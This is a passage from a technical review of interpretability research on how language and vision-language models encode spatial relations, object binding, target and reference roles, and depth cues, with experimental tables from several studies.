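| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most informative because the second exchange undid the first, as the formula predicts. If the added vectors merely disrupted the model, making both exchanges would have done at least as much damage as making one. Random vectors left accuracy at 97% or more.

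Binding IDs are reusable, since vectors computed on one task also worked on others. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of two families, but also found a task that the models solved differently.

But binding IDs don't specify which object is left of which. In "The cup is left of the table. The lamp is left of the sofa," one ID could connect the cup with the table and another the lamp with the sofa. This would solve the problem that simple tensor products have with two facts, but the model must still mark the target and the reference within each pair. The task with capitals doesn't require such a mark because people live in countries and never the reverse, whereas a cup and a table can each fill either role.

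### Order codes and lookups

Later studies describe binding as a lookup that depends on the order in which things appear. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), a language model that reads a story about Bob and Carla marks Bob as the first character and Carla as the second. The code for "first" occupies a small set of directions and stays the same whatever the character's name is.

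The model uses two copies of such a code. One copy, the address, is stored at a token with information that the model will use later. The other, the pointer, is stored at the later token where the model uses that information. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and copies the information to the later token. If a model used this method to answer "What is left of the table?", the table would supply the pointer and the model would retrieve the cup.

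Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order isn't enough in longer texts. In their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. They patch in the last token's activation from a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The answer then depends on what the patched activation contains:

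| Content of the patched activation | Answer about the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

When a text contained 20 groups of words, order alone determined Gemma-2-2B's answer only for groups near the beginning or end. For groups in the middle, order accounted for about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups, as if the model had only an approximate position. The other two mechanisms compensated for this imprecision. A mathematical model combining all three mechanisms agreed 95% with the network's next-word predictions. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

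Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain that a transformer needs the pointer to a word because attention only carries information forward. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose activation contains "tea". It first has to retrieve a pointer to Tim from a later token.

Most experiments on spatial relations use two or three objects, and order codes work best with so few. The results may therefore make the models' method look tidier than it is in a long description. Order of mention also doesn't determine which object is the target.

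### Using places to find objects in images

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for an equivalent code in Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave the model an image of several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining one. At the caption's last token, activations grouped by that object's position in the image in layers 19–20, and by its colour and shape in layers 23–27. The model therefore seems to compute the position first and then retrieve the features of the object there. In their last-token patching, Kelly Cui and colleagues found the same two steps in Qwen2-VL-7B and similar ones in four other models.

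Assouel and colleagues tested the second step by changing the keys that attention uses to find image tokens. For two places A and B, they computed the average difference between keys:

D = average key at B − average key at A

They added D to the keys of the object at A, subtracted it from the keys of the object at B, and asked the model to name the colour of the object at A. When they made the change in layers 21–28, the model gave the colour of the object at B instead in 93–99% of cases. The change was much less effective in the earlier layers or in all layers at once.

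This exchange is like the one in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, but with places instead of order in a text. Such an index lets the model pick out one object without using its colour or shape. To answer "Is the cup left or right of the table?", the model has to pick out both objects and keep track of which one is being located relative to the other.

### Mistakes when objects share features

A model may also compare the wrong objects. In a scene with a green L, a red L and a green T, finding the green L requires combining colour with shape. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave such scenes to four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always detected a green circle among red circles, even with 50 red ones. Asked to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of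 the time with five objects and much less often with more. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop, because the models made no errors with as many circles.

Campbell and colleagues then had the models describe scenes and counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. Given this triplet, a model might report a yellow X that isn't in the picture. The models made more mistakes in scenes with more triplets. In a separate task, GPT-4V's accuracy at judging whether two objects had the same colour or shape rose from 80% to 91% when each pair of objects had its own image. So some apparent failures with relations come from mixing up the objects.

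They argue that these mistakes imply reusable codes for colour and shape, because a model with an unrelated code for each combination would have no separate colour and shape codes to mix up. I think this is evidence against purely conjunctive codes. But a model could also confuse similar combinations if its code were partly conjunctive and gave them similar vectors.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, Assouel and colleagues connected the mistakes with the codes for places, which were weaker when objects shared features. They took the average last-token activation for each place from scenes with distinct objects and inserted it at layer 18 in scenes with shared features:

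| Scene | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. However, the inserted activation came from scenes in which the missing object was in the correct place, so it gave the model the correct location. The result shows that many mistakes arise before or during the search for the place, but not that a stronger code would have let the model find the right place by itself.

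Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still directs more attention to wrong objects when they share a feature with the target. Its activations for coloured letters also correlated more strongly with the ideal pattern for a reusable code (0.93) than with that for a conjunctive code (0.63).

They then fine-tuned one copy of the model to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Both learned to find a single target among 49 other objects. Only the copy that listed the objects still succeeded when there were more targets, although extra targets should make the search easier. The test targets were combinations of colour and letter that had not been targets in training, but at least some had appeared in training among the other objects.

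Listing objects gives each one its own words, which separates their features as a written description does. The main evidence comes from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and newer models have replaced the ones Campbell and colleagues tested. We can't infer from either study how the largest current models handle such scenes.

### The same scene as an image and as text

The most direct evidence about targets and references comes from *Who Is Left of Whom?* by Song, Paperno and Gatt. They gave the same scenes to models under three conditions:

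- The vision-language model receives the image and a question.
- The vision-language model receives a written description of the scene, along with a blank image.
- The language backbone, in its original form before training with images, receives the description alone.

Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the input, while comparing the last two shows the effect of training with images. The researchers tested ten vision-language models and counted how often each got both questions right in a role reversal or location swap. These are the results on What'sUp for the three models that they later examined internally:

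| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Both right, role reversal | Both right, location swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Image | 88.9% | 81.0% | 78.3% |
| | Description | 66.6% | 47.2% | 36.2% |
| | Backbone | 45.4% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Image | 93.6% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| | Description | 85.2% | 74.4% | 70.1% |
| | Backbone | 64.2% | 31.0% | 36.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | Image | 84.5% | 72.9% | 70.3% |
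| | Description | 82.0% | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| | Backbone | 72.6% | 46.5% | 45.5% |

Some gap is inevitable, because getting two questions right is harder than getting one right. But we can use the gap to work out what kind of mistakes the models make. Accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right plus half the share with exactly one right. For LLaVA with images, the share with exactly one right is therefore:

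2 × (88.85% − 81.03%) = 15.6%

The two questions have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer to both (assuming it always picks one of the two options). Both answers were wrong in only 3.3% of pairs, so when LLaVA fails a role reversal, it usually repeats its answer. InternVL's backbone gave the same answer to both questions in about two thirds of pairs, which can't be inferred from its 64% accuracy alone.

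Training with images generally helped the models use written descriptions too, with a few exceptions such as Qwen3-VL-8B on synthetic scenes. Those scenes contain two or three coloured shapes, and five of the ten models made no mistakes on them when given the image.

### From the scene to the question to the answer

Song and colleagues next patched activations between pairs of runs with opposite answers. They used synthetic scenes with three objects in a row and questions about two of them.

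After two objects' locations were swapped, patching the scene's tokens in early to middle layers restored the original answer. Patching the two objects' names in the question became effective in middle layers, and patching the last token became effective in late layers. With images, patching all the image tokens restored almost every answer. Patching only the two objects' tokens worked less well than patching the rows or columns through them, which fits the earlier finding that the background also contains location information. With descriptions, patching the objects' names in the description restored up to 95% of answers in the vision-language models and 73% in the backbones.

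After a role reversal, the tokens that mattered were the object names in the question and, later, the last token. The model therefore seems to combine location and role at or after those names.

To test whether the locations at those names come from the scene, the researchers patched the scene's tokens with those from another scene and measured the location codes at the names in later layers. The difference between the target's and the reference's codes moved towards the difference in the other scene, and many answers changed. Patching all image tokens changed 51–69% of answers, averaged over all layers.

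They then left the scene alone and exchanged the location codes at the names. If the cup is on the left and the table on the right, this means:

h(cup) ← h(cup) + α·[ID(right) − ID(left)]

h(table) ← h(table) + α·[ID(left) − ID(right)]

ID(left) is the location code for the left, extracted in much the same way as the spatial IDs. The roles stay the same, so the answer should reverse. These are the shares of answers that did so at the most effective layer:

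| Model | Image | Description | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.8% | 87.0% | 65.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 87.5% | 82.3% | 46.4% |

The control vectors had much weaker effects, so location codes help to determine the answer even when the model gets a description of the scene instead of an image. The previous experiments on text found little sign of locations in spatial descriptions, possibly because those descriptions stated relations between pairs, while Song and colleagues' list objects along a row or column. The lower figures for the backbones suggest that these codes are weaker there, or that the backbones also rely on something else.

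### A direction for target and reference

To isolate the role, Song and colleagues compared the same object in the same scene when it was the target and when it was the reference. They did this both in target-first questions, such as "Is the cup to the left or right of the table?", and in reference-first ones, which begin "Relative to the table, is the cup". For each object o, they computed:

d(o) = ½·[h(o, target) − h(o, reference)] in target-first questions + ½·[h(o, target) − h(o, reference)] in reference-first questions

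The role direction, d_role, is the average of d(o) over the training examples. To see why they needed both forms, suppose that an activation is the sum of an object, its location, its order in the question and its role. The object and the location are the same in each subtraction, so they cancel:

target first: role(target) − role(reference) + first − second

reference first: role(target) − role(reference) + second − first

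Averaging the two removes the order and leaves role(target) − role(reference). Real activations may not be exactly additive, so the researchers checked whether the differences for individual objects agreed with the average in scenes they hadn't used to compute it. The differences pointed in similar directions in all three models and all three conditions.

The role direction could still encode grammar rather than spatial role. In both forms, the target comes after "is the" and the reference comes after a preposition, "of" or "to". In a target-first question, the model computes the activation at "cup" before it processes anything about left or right, so at that point it can mark the cup only as the subject of the question. A question such as "Does the table have the cup on its left or right?" would separate the two possibilities, because the table is the grammatical subject but is still the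 reference.

A code for grammar could nevertheless be what the model uses to assign roles. To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers subtracted it from the target's name and added it to the reference's:

h(target) ← h(target) − α·d_role

h(reference) ← h(reference) + α·d_role

At α = 1, this should turn each role into the other, because role(target) − [role(target) − role(reference)] = role(reference). In early to middle layers, the intervention reduced the models' preference for the correct answer more than random vectors of the same length perpendicular to d_role did. The effect grew as α rose from 0.5 to 1.5 and appeared in both forms of question.

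This shows that the direction matters. The formula also predicts that if d_role contains the whole role code, exchanging the roles will reverse the answer, not just weaken the preference for it. Song and colleagues measured the size of the preference in this experiment but did not count reversals, so their result is compatible with a role code that is only partly in this direction.

### From coloured shapes to photographs

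They also strengthened the roles by adding the direction to the target and subtracting it from the reference. This requires knowing which object the question is about but not where either object is, so the added vectors can't reveal the answer. They computed the direction and chose the layer and strength on synthetic scenes, then applied it unchanged to three sets of photographs. The third, GQA-Spatial, has 264 left/right relations in 233 images.

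The next table shows how many percentage points the change added to the share of role reversals with both answers right. Each cell gives the range over the three models:

| Test set | Image | Description | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, subset A | +0.5 to +3.3 | +2.2 to +7.8 | +3.3 to +8.8 |
| COCO-Spatial | +0.9 to +3.4 | +2.8 to +7.4 | +2.3 to +13.2 |
| GQA-Spatial, left/right | 0.0 to +3.0 | −0.2 to +11.4 | +3.8 to +17.8 |

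The gains were largest with written descriptions of the photographs. With the photographs themselves, the gains were at most 3.4 points, partly because some models had little room to improve. InternVL, for example, already got both answers right for 94–98% of the reversals. LLaVA improved from 87.7% to 91.1% on COCO-Spatial, which removed more than a quarter of its failures.

Accuracy also rose in most settings but fell slightly in a few. On What'sUp, the share of location swaps with both answers right tended to rise as well. We would expect this if unclear roles had caused some of those mistakes, but also if the model had become better at reading the question in general. The gains are measured against the unchanged model, so they don't rule out that another vector of similar size would also help.

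### Is the relation computed from two locations and a role?

Song and colleagues conclude that the models compare the locations at the object names according to the objects' roles. The simplest version of this account gives the target a role of r = +1 and the reference a role of r = −1:

score = r(cup)·x(cup) + r(table)·x(table)

If the cup is at x = 2 and the table is at x = 5, a question about the cup gives 2 − 5 = −3, or "left". Reversing the roles gives −2 + 5 = +3, or "right". Swapping the locations gives 5 − 2 = +3, also "right". Doing both gives −5 + 2 = −3, or "left" again.

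The formula multiplies the role by the location, but in the experiments the model adds codes for the role and the location to the same activation. Adding the two names' activations with equal weights would lose the information about which location goes with which role, so some later step must use the role to determine how the location affects the result.

Attention could do this. Suppose that one head gives the target a weight of 0.9 and the reference 0.1, and another head does the reverse. For a question about the cup, they collect these locations:

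first head: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3

second head: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7

The difference is −2.4, so the answer is "left". If the question is about the table, the heads' results are swapped and the difference is +2.4. The role code determines where each head attends, and the location code determines what it collects. This mechanism would work for any pair of objects, but Song and colleagues did not identify heads that implement it.

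The results so far fit this account. Exchanging the location codes reverses many answers, and weakening the role code makes the right answer less likely. But the researchers made these changes separately. Feng and Steinhardt's strongest evidence came from making two exchanges that should cancel out. The equivalent here would be to exchange both locations and roles at the names in the question. If the account is right, this should restore the original answer, which two unrelated disruptions would be unlikely to do.

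Even if the account is right, the model may store the result as a relation direction. When it reaches "table" in "Is the cup to the left or right of the table?", attention can bring the cup's location to that token, and the model could compute "left" there. Swapping the location codes in an earlier layer would then reverse both the stored relation and the answer.

### New objects or only new scenes?

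These components have passed different tests of transfer:

| Component | Examples used to find it | Examples used to test it | Transfer to new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding IDs | Names and attributes in one task | Other binding tasks | Yes, in text |
| Codes for places in image keys | Coloured shapes in a grid | The same kind of scene | Not shown |
| Location codes at names (Song and colleagues) | 36 coloured shapes | New scenes from the same set of shapes | Not shown |
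| Spatial IDs at names (Kang and colleagues) | Computer-rendered objects | Photographs | Yes |
| Role direction, weakened | Coloured shapes | New synthetic scenes | Not shown |
| Role direction, strengthened | Coloured shapes | Photographs and descriptions of them | Yes, with modest gains for images |

The researchers found the role direction using red circles and blue squares, so both objects in each photograph, such as a mug and a chair, test whether it carries over to new objects. The models had seen such objects in training, but the researchers had not used them to compute the direction. The questions, however, followed the same two forms that the researchers had used to compute it. The evidence that the role code carries over is therefore stronger for other objects than for other ways of asking.

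There is no equivalent evidence for the comparison itself. Models' correct answers about many photographs suggest that the comparison is fairly general, but researchers haven't yet isolated it and tested it on pairs of new objects.

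## For which relations and scenes does transfer fail?

Most of the evidence for reusable spatial codes concerns left and right, where comparing two horizontal positions gives the answer. Other relations have been harder to isolate. Tehenan and colleagues steered a language model towards "behind" in only 5 of 100 trials. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing the code for an object's height also changed answers about depth. The LLaVA result suggests that a direction may encode something that usually accompanies a relation instead of the relation itself. Testing on new objects can't reveal this, because such a direction may still transfer to any object.

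### Higher in the picture, farther away

Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, studied this problem for distance from the camera. Suppose a camera with focal length f is at height H above flat ground. An object on the ground at distance Z appears below the horizon by:

y = f·H / Z

With f = 1 and H = 1.5 metres, a chair 3 metres away is 0.5 below the horizon and one 6 metres away is 0.25 below it, so the farther chair is higher in the picture. The rule fails for objects that aren't on the ground, such as a nearby lamp hanging from the ceiling.

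Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in two benchmarks by whether the farther object was higher in the image ("consistent") or lower ("counter"), and set aside pairs at nearly the same height. EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of indoor scenes, has 976 consistent questions and 129 counter ones, so a rule that compared only height would order 88% of these pairs correctly (976/1,105). The rule would do about as well on new objects, because the link between height and distance comes from the camera, not the objects.

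All 17 models and fine-tuned versions did worse on the counter questions, where the farther object was lower. After training on 2 million spatial examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 24.0% on these questions and 60.9% on those where the farther object was higher. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

The bias did not consistently intensify with more training data, although Min and colleagues write that it does. Qwen's gap grew from 22 to 37 points, but NVILA-Lite-2B's widened from 22 to 42 points after 80,000 examples and had narrowed to 20 after 2 million. Molmo-7B's gap followed a similar path, rising from 29 to 36 points and then falling to 26.

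### Difference vectors from swapped questions

To examine the representations, Min and colleagues used role reversal. They asked "Is A to the left or right of B?" and then "Is B to the left or right of A?" about the same image, and subtracted the activations at the last token of an intermediate layer:

δ = h(question about B) − h(question about A)

Much of what the two questions share, such as the image, cancels out. For each axis (horizontal, vertical and distance) they reversed the sign of the vectors from one of the two opposite relations, so that all N vectors should point the same way. Axis coherence is the average cosine between them:

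Coh = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × sum over all pairs i < j of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ)

Like the parallelism score of Bernardi and colleagues, it is 1 if all the vectors are parallel and about 0 if they are unrelated. A second measure compares the vertical and distance axes:

entanglement = ¼ × [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

Each word here stands for the average difference vector of that relation. The result is positive if "above" points the same way as "far". The last two columns of this table give accuracy on EmbSpatial-Bench:

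| Model | Coherence, horizontal | Coherence, vertical | Coherence, distance | Entanglement | Consistent | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| Molmo-7B, 2 million examples | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 65.3% | 39.5% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 49.0% | 27.1% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2 million examples | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 60.7% | 41.1% |
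| RoboRefer-2B | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 54.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2 million examples | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 60.9% | 24.0% |

Distance has the lowest coherence in every model. The average vectors for "left" and "right" are nearly opposite and roughly at right angles to the other two axes. The vector for "above" partly lines up with the one for "far", and an entanglement of 0.55 corresponds to an angle of about 57° between these two vectors.

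The opposition between "left" and "right" is weaker evidence than it looks. If the benchmark had named the two objects in the other order, the same pair of questions would have produced −δ and counted towards the opposite relation. As long as that order is arbitrary, the averages for "left" and "right" will be opposite whatever the model represents. "Far" and "close" are also nearly opposite, even where the coherence of the distance axis is only 0.04. Coherence is better evidence of a shared direction, and in most versions it is higher for the vertical axis than for the horizontal one. Left and right differ from the other relations in their independence from the other axes.

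Min and colleagues argue that models with well-separated axes are more robust. Their main example is RoboRefer, which shares its base model with NVILA but was trained on more than 20 million examples, some with depth measurements. Compared with NVILA trained on 2 million examples, RoboRefer has a more coherent and less entangled distance axis and answers more of the counter questions correctly (60% versus 41%). Across models, distance coherence measured on synthetic scenes also correlated with accuracy on the counter questions of both benchmarks (0.76 and 0.80).

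But low entanglement isn't enough for robustness, since the original Molmo has the lowest entanglement in the table and gets only 35% of the counter questions right. RoboRefer also has a wider accuracy gap between consistent and counter questions (27 points) than the fine-tuned NVILA (20 points), though it does better on both kinds, possibly because its training set is much larger.

Low coherence may also result from wrong answers rather than cause them. Suppose a model's difference vectors for distance all lie exactly along one direction, but only a share p of them point the right way because the model often gets the order wrong. Two vectors then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² and are opposite with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average cosine is (2p − 1)². With p = 0.6 this is 0.04, about the value for Qwen. Changing the activations could show whether the distance axis affects the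 answers, but Min and colleagues only compared models.

Some evidence suggests that the failure lies at least partly in how the model reads out the relation. Enhao Cui and colleagues cite a study in which the objects' depth order could still be decoded from their image tokens when the model's answer followed a misleading cue. Writing the decoded direction back into those tokens shifted the answers.

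### A tunnel that separates height from distance

Photographs contain several cues to depth, so Min and colleagues also built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-rendered scenes of a square corridor. Two objects stay at fixed distances from the camera, and each moves through 16 positions around the walls, floor and ceiling. This gives 256 arrangements in which the same object is always farther away but may be higher or lower in the picture. Twelve variations in colour, shape, size and lighting bring the total to 3,072 images. Each image comes with four yes-or-no questions, which vary the order of the objects and ask about both "closer" and "farther".

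The score is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, where 0.5 is chance. Each cell gives the score when the farther object is higher, then when it is lower:

| Model | Before spatial training | 400,000 examples | 2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.57 / 0.49 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.63 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.88 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.65 / 0.35 |

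Molmo and NVILA seem to have learned the shortcut first and then come to rely on it less. Qwen remained at chance overall, so its smaller gap after training doesn't indicate better depth perception. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.95 and 0.88.

Models can use size as well as height as a shortcut for judging depth. In another version of the tunnel, Min and colleagues kept the distances fixed and made one object larger as the other shrank. After training on 2 million examples, Molmo scored 0.89 when the farther object was much smaller than the nearer one and 0.64 when it was much larger. Before training, these scores were 0.61 and 0.55, so training made the model better at judging depth but also more dependent on size.

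For three proprietary configurations, only final answers could be scored. GPT-5.2 got 67% right when the farther object was higher and 55% when it was lower. With reasoning on, it got 98% and 92%. Gemini-2.5-Pro got 91% and 93%, so the bias isn't inevitable.

Whether models with more separated axes are also more robust depends on the score used. RoboRefer's axes are less entangled than those of NVILA after 2 million examples, and its gap is smaller when measured by probabilities (0.05 versus 0.13) but larger when measured by final answers (8 points versus 4).

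### "In front of", from whose viewpoint?

"In front of the car" can mean between the car and the camera, or on the side that the car faces. In the second sense, two locations aren't enough. If u is the direction in which the reference faces, and positions are taken from a floor plan, the comparison is:

score = u·(position of target − position of reference)

If a ball is at (5, 2) and a car is at (3, 2), the difference in location is (2, 0). If the car faces right, u = (1, 0) and the score is 2, so the ball is in front. If the car turns round, u = (−1, 0) and the score is −2, so the ball is behind, although neither object has changed location. A model therefore has to combine the difference in location with the direction the reference object faces, which varies from scene to scene.

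Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, tested this with COMFORT, a set of rendered scenes. One part shows a basketball at 36 positions around a reference object with a clear front, such as a car, horse or sofa, with a person also in the scene. The questions about the ball specify the viewpoint of the camera, the person or the reference object, or leave the viewpoint open.

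When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models clearly preferred the camera's. When told to use the reference object's or the person's viewpoint, all nine scored close to 50% on yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o got 78.3% right from the camera's viewpoint but averaged 60.3% across all three viewpoints, so it must have averaged about 51% on the other two. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

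A later result suggests that the problem persisted in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) reports that removing the image lowered this model's performance by 14.80% on tasks from the camera's viewpoint but raised it by 1.12% on tasks from another viewpoint, so seeing the scene gave no net benefit on the latter. The proposed explanation is that the camera's view interferes with switching to the other viewpoint.

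It isn't clear where the information is lost. SpaRRTa's most flexible probes did well above chance when the answer depended on a human figure's viewpoint, so image encoders keep some of the necessary information. That suggests the failure is in how that information is read out, although those probes may have relied on codes specific to each trio of objects.

Even from the camera's viewpoint, "in front of" depends on a convention. English speakers call the far side of a ball "behind", whereas Hausa speakers usually call it "in front". In Lee, Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o followed the English convention in Hausa too. A model could therefore compare depths correctly for every pair of objects and still use the wrong word in another language.

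### Support and containment

A mug on a table and a mug hanging above it can both be higher than the tabletop. "On" also requires contact and support, which codes for the two objects' locations don't include. A model may instead recognise "on" from how a mug's base looks where it meets a surface.

Enhao Cui and colleagues found signs that models use the encoder's position code less for vertical relations than for horizontal ones. In five models, mirroring the column numbers changed 83–96% of left/right answers on CV-Bench, but mirroring the row numbers changed only 46–70% of above/below answers. They counted only questions a model answered correctly for both the original photograph and its flipped version.

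They also flipped the content of What'sUp photographs while leaving the position code unchanged. A model that relied only on the position code should return to its answer for the original photograph. "On" and "under" answers matched those for a fully flipped picture more often than left/right answers did, as we would expect if the local appearance of support matters. However, some of the answers that didn't match had moved to a wrong option on the other axis instead of returning to the original. When only returns to the original answer are counted, the two kinds of relation differed clearly in just one model, InternVL3-2B. So it remains unknown whether these models have a code for support that is separate from height and local appearance.

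Containment raises the same difficulty, because a ball in a box and a ball in front of the box may occupy the same row and column. Davidson and colleagues used probes to detect containment in image encoders where similarity scores did not reveal it, but this doesn't show whether vision-language models use such information. Steering an object's row or column, as Kang and colleagues did, can't show this either, because neither determines whether the ball is inside the box.

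### "Between", and chains of relations

"Between" involves one target and two references. For objects in a row, the target is between the references if one is to its left and the other to its right:

(x_first − x_target) × (x_second − x_target) < 0

No weighted sum of the three positions can replace this product. If the positions are listed as (first reference, target, second reference), the target is between the references in (1, 3, 5) and (5, 3, 1), and outside them in (2, 1, 4) and (4, 5, 2). Both pairs average to (3, 3, 3). A weighted sum of the average equals the average of the weighted sums, so a weighted sum that separated the two cases with a threshold would have to be both above and below that threshold at (3, 3, 3).

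"Between" has an advantage over "left of" as a test case because a linear probe can't compute it from location codes of the form object + x·v. If a linear probe found "between" for new objects in varied positions, the network would have had to compute part of the relation itself or code location in a more complex way. The trained encoders in Davidson and colleagues' study were less reliable on "between" than on "above" and "below", but the drop in reliability could have arisen before or during the averaging of each image into one vector.

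Chains of relations need several comparisons, and the best format depends on the chain. If the cup is left of the lamp and the lamp is left of the sofa, adding the two relation directions gives 2·r(left), which correctly places the cup left of the sofa. If the lamp is right of the sofa, the sum is r(left) − r(left) = 0. This is correct, because the description doesn't determine whether the cup or the sofa is further left. Location codes make this case harder, because the model has to give the cup and the sofa specific positions. If it puts the cup at x = 1, the sofa at x = 2 and the lamp at x = 3, it will answer that the cup is left of the sofa, which the description doesn't imply.

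Some small models do poorly on longer chains of relations. On the scrambled relational problems set by An and colleagues, even the best probe recovered only part of the final position, which suggests that the models encode it incompletely. But Llama-3-8B did far worse on the problems than Qwen2.5-7B despite similar probe scores, so part of its failure must come after the encoding.

### Unusual arrangements

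Familiar objects can also bias a model's answer. If the cups in its training data are mostly on tables, it may answer "on" when a cup is under one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using 160 pictures of usual arrangements and 80 of unusual ones. They used an image generator to recreate pictures from What'sUp and similar sets, then to move the same objects into a relation that a language model had judged unnatural. Two people checked every picture and had to agree on the relation. Of 208 edited pictures, 128 failed the check.

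Qwen3-VL-32B chose the right relation out of six for 83.2% of the usual arrangements and 41.2% of the unusual ones. This large gap could come from object identity or from the relations, which also differ between the two sets. The source pictures included no examples of "top" or "bottom". The full set has 240 pictures, with a limit of 40 per relation. If that limit covers usual and unusual pictures together, each of the six relations must have exactly 40, and the 80 unusual pictures are those for "top" and "bottom". The model might then be worse at these two answers whatever the objects are.

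Wang and colleagues found that the model scored 80.8% on simple coloured shapes with the same six answers. This score doesn't show whether the model struggles with unusual pictures or with "top" and "bottom" in general. If each relation appeared equally often, the model could have scored 80.8% by getting the other four relations entirely right and only 42% of the "top" and "bottom" questions right, which is almost the same as its score on the unusual pictures. Separate scores for each relation would help distinguish these explanations, as would tests on unusual arrangements that use "left" and "behind".

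If a model detects the spatial relation but answers from habit, a few examples with correct answers should help it use the picture. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on unusual arrangements by 5.2 points in the 32-billion-parameter model and 12.3 points in the 235-billion-parameter model, and hardly changed accuracy on usual ones. Hiding the image tokens that most clearly identified the objects also helped more than hiding random tokens. Both results suggest that some of the failure comes from not using spatial information the model already represents, but for the smaller model most of the gap between usual and unusual arrangements remained.

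Balancing the arrangements in a dataset prevents habits from raising a model's score, but it doesn't show that the model has none. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested a language model without images on synthetic scenes in which objects appeared equally often in every arrangement. The model's accuracy was low, which the researchers took as a sign that expectations from language contribute little. But a model that always answered "above" for a man and a chair would also score no better than chance on such scenes. Its habit would show up only if its accuracy on usual and unusual arrangements were compared.

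Asking a second question with the two objects' roles swapped can help distinguish such habits from a failure to track roles. If a lamp is on the floor under a table, a model that expects lamps to be above tables gets both questions wrong, whereas a model that loses track of the roles gives the same answer twice and gets one right. Enhao Cui and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors in their experiments were repeated answers, which a fixed expectation about where the two objects belong wouldn't produce.

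## What makes a reusable relation code form in training?

A network that sees only a few pairs of objects in training can memorise them instead of learning a comparison that works for any pair. To address this, some researchers build the comparison into the network's design, while others keep an ordinary design and vary the training examples.

### One function for every pair

Santoro and colleagues took the first route in 2017 with the Relation Network:

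answer = f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ))

Each vector o represents an object or a patch of the image. A small network, g, processes two of these vectors at a time. The model sums g's outputs over all ordered pairs, and a second small network, f, turns the total into an answer. Because g uses the same weights for every pair, such as the cup with the table and the lamp with the sofa, what it learns from one pair affects how it treats the others.

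But sharing weights doesn't make g general. It still receives everything about both objects, so it could learn a separate rule for each familiar pair. The sum can also lose the order of the objects. If g returned only the difference in position, a cup at x = 2 and a table at x = 5 would contribute (2 − 5) + (5 − 2) = 0. To avoid this, g must also depend on which object the question is about.

Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2020), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, built in the subtraction itself. Each of the 32 heads in their PrediNet uses attention to pick out two objects, E₁ and E₂, and computes:

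D = E₁W − E₂W

All heads share the matrix W, which projects each object's vector onto 16 directions. These vectors include the objects' coordinates, so if one direction is horizontal position, one number in D is x₁ − x₂. Later layers receive only these differences and the two positions.

To test transfer, they trained networks on images of objects in a 3 × 3 grid. The training objects had 37 shapes and 25 colours, and the test objects, striped squares, shared neither shapes nor colours with them. The networks differed only in their middle part. Guessing would score 50%:

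| Task | Plain two-layer network | Relation Network | Attention | PrediNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects match | 94.0% | 72.9% | 93.7% | 100% |
| The outer two of three objects match | 97.3% | 65.2% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| The top object also appears in the bottom row | 87.3% | 62.6% | 80.8% | 96.9% |
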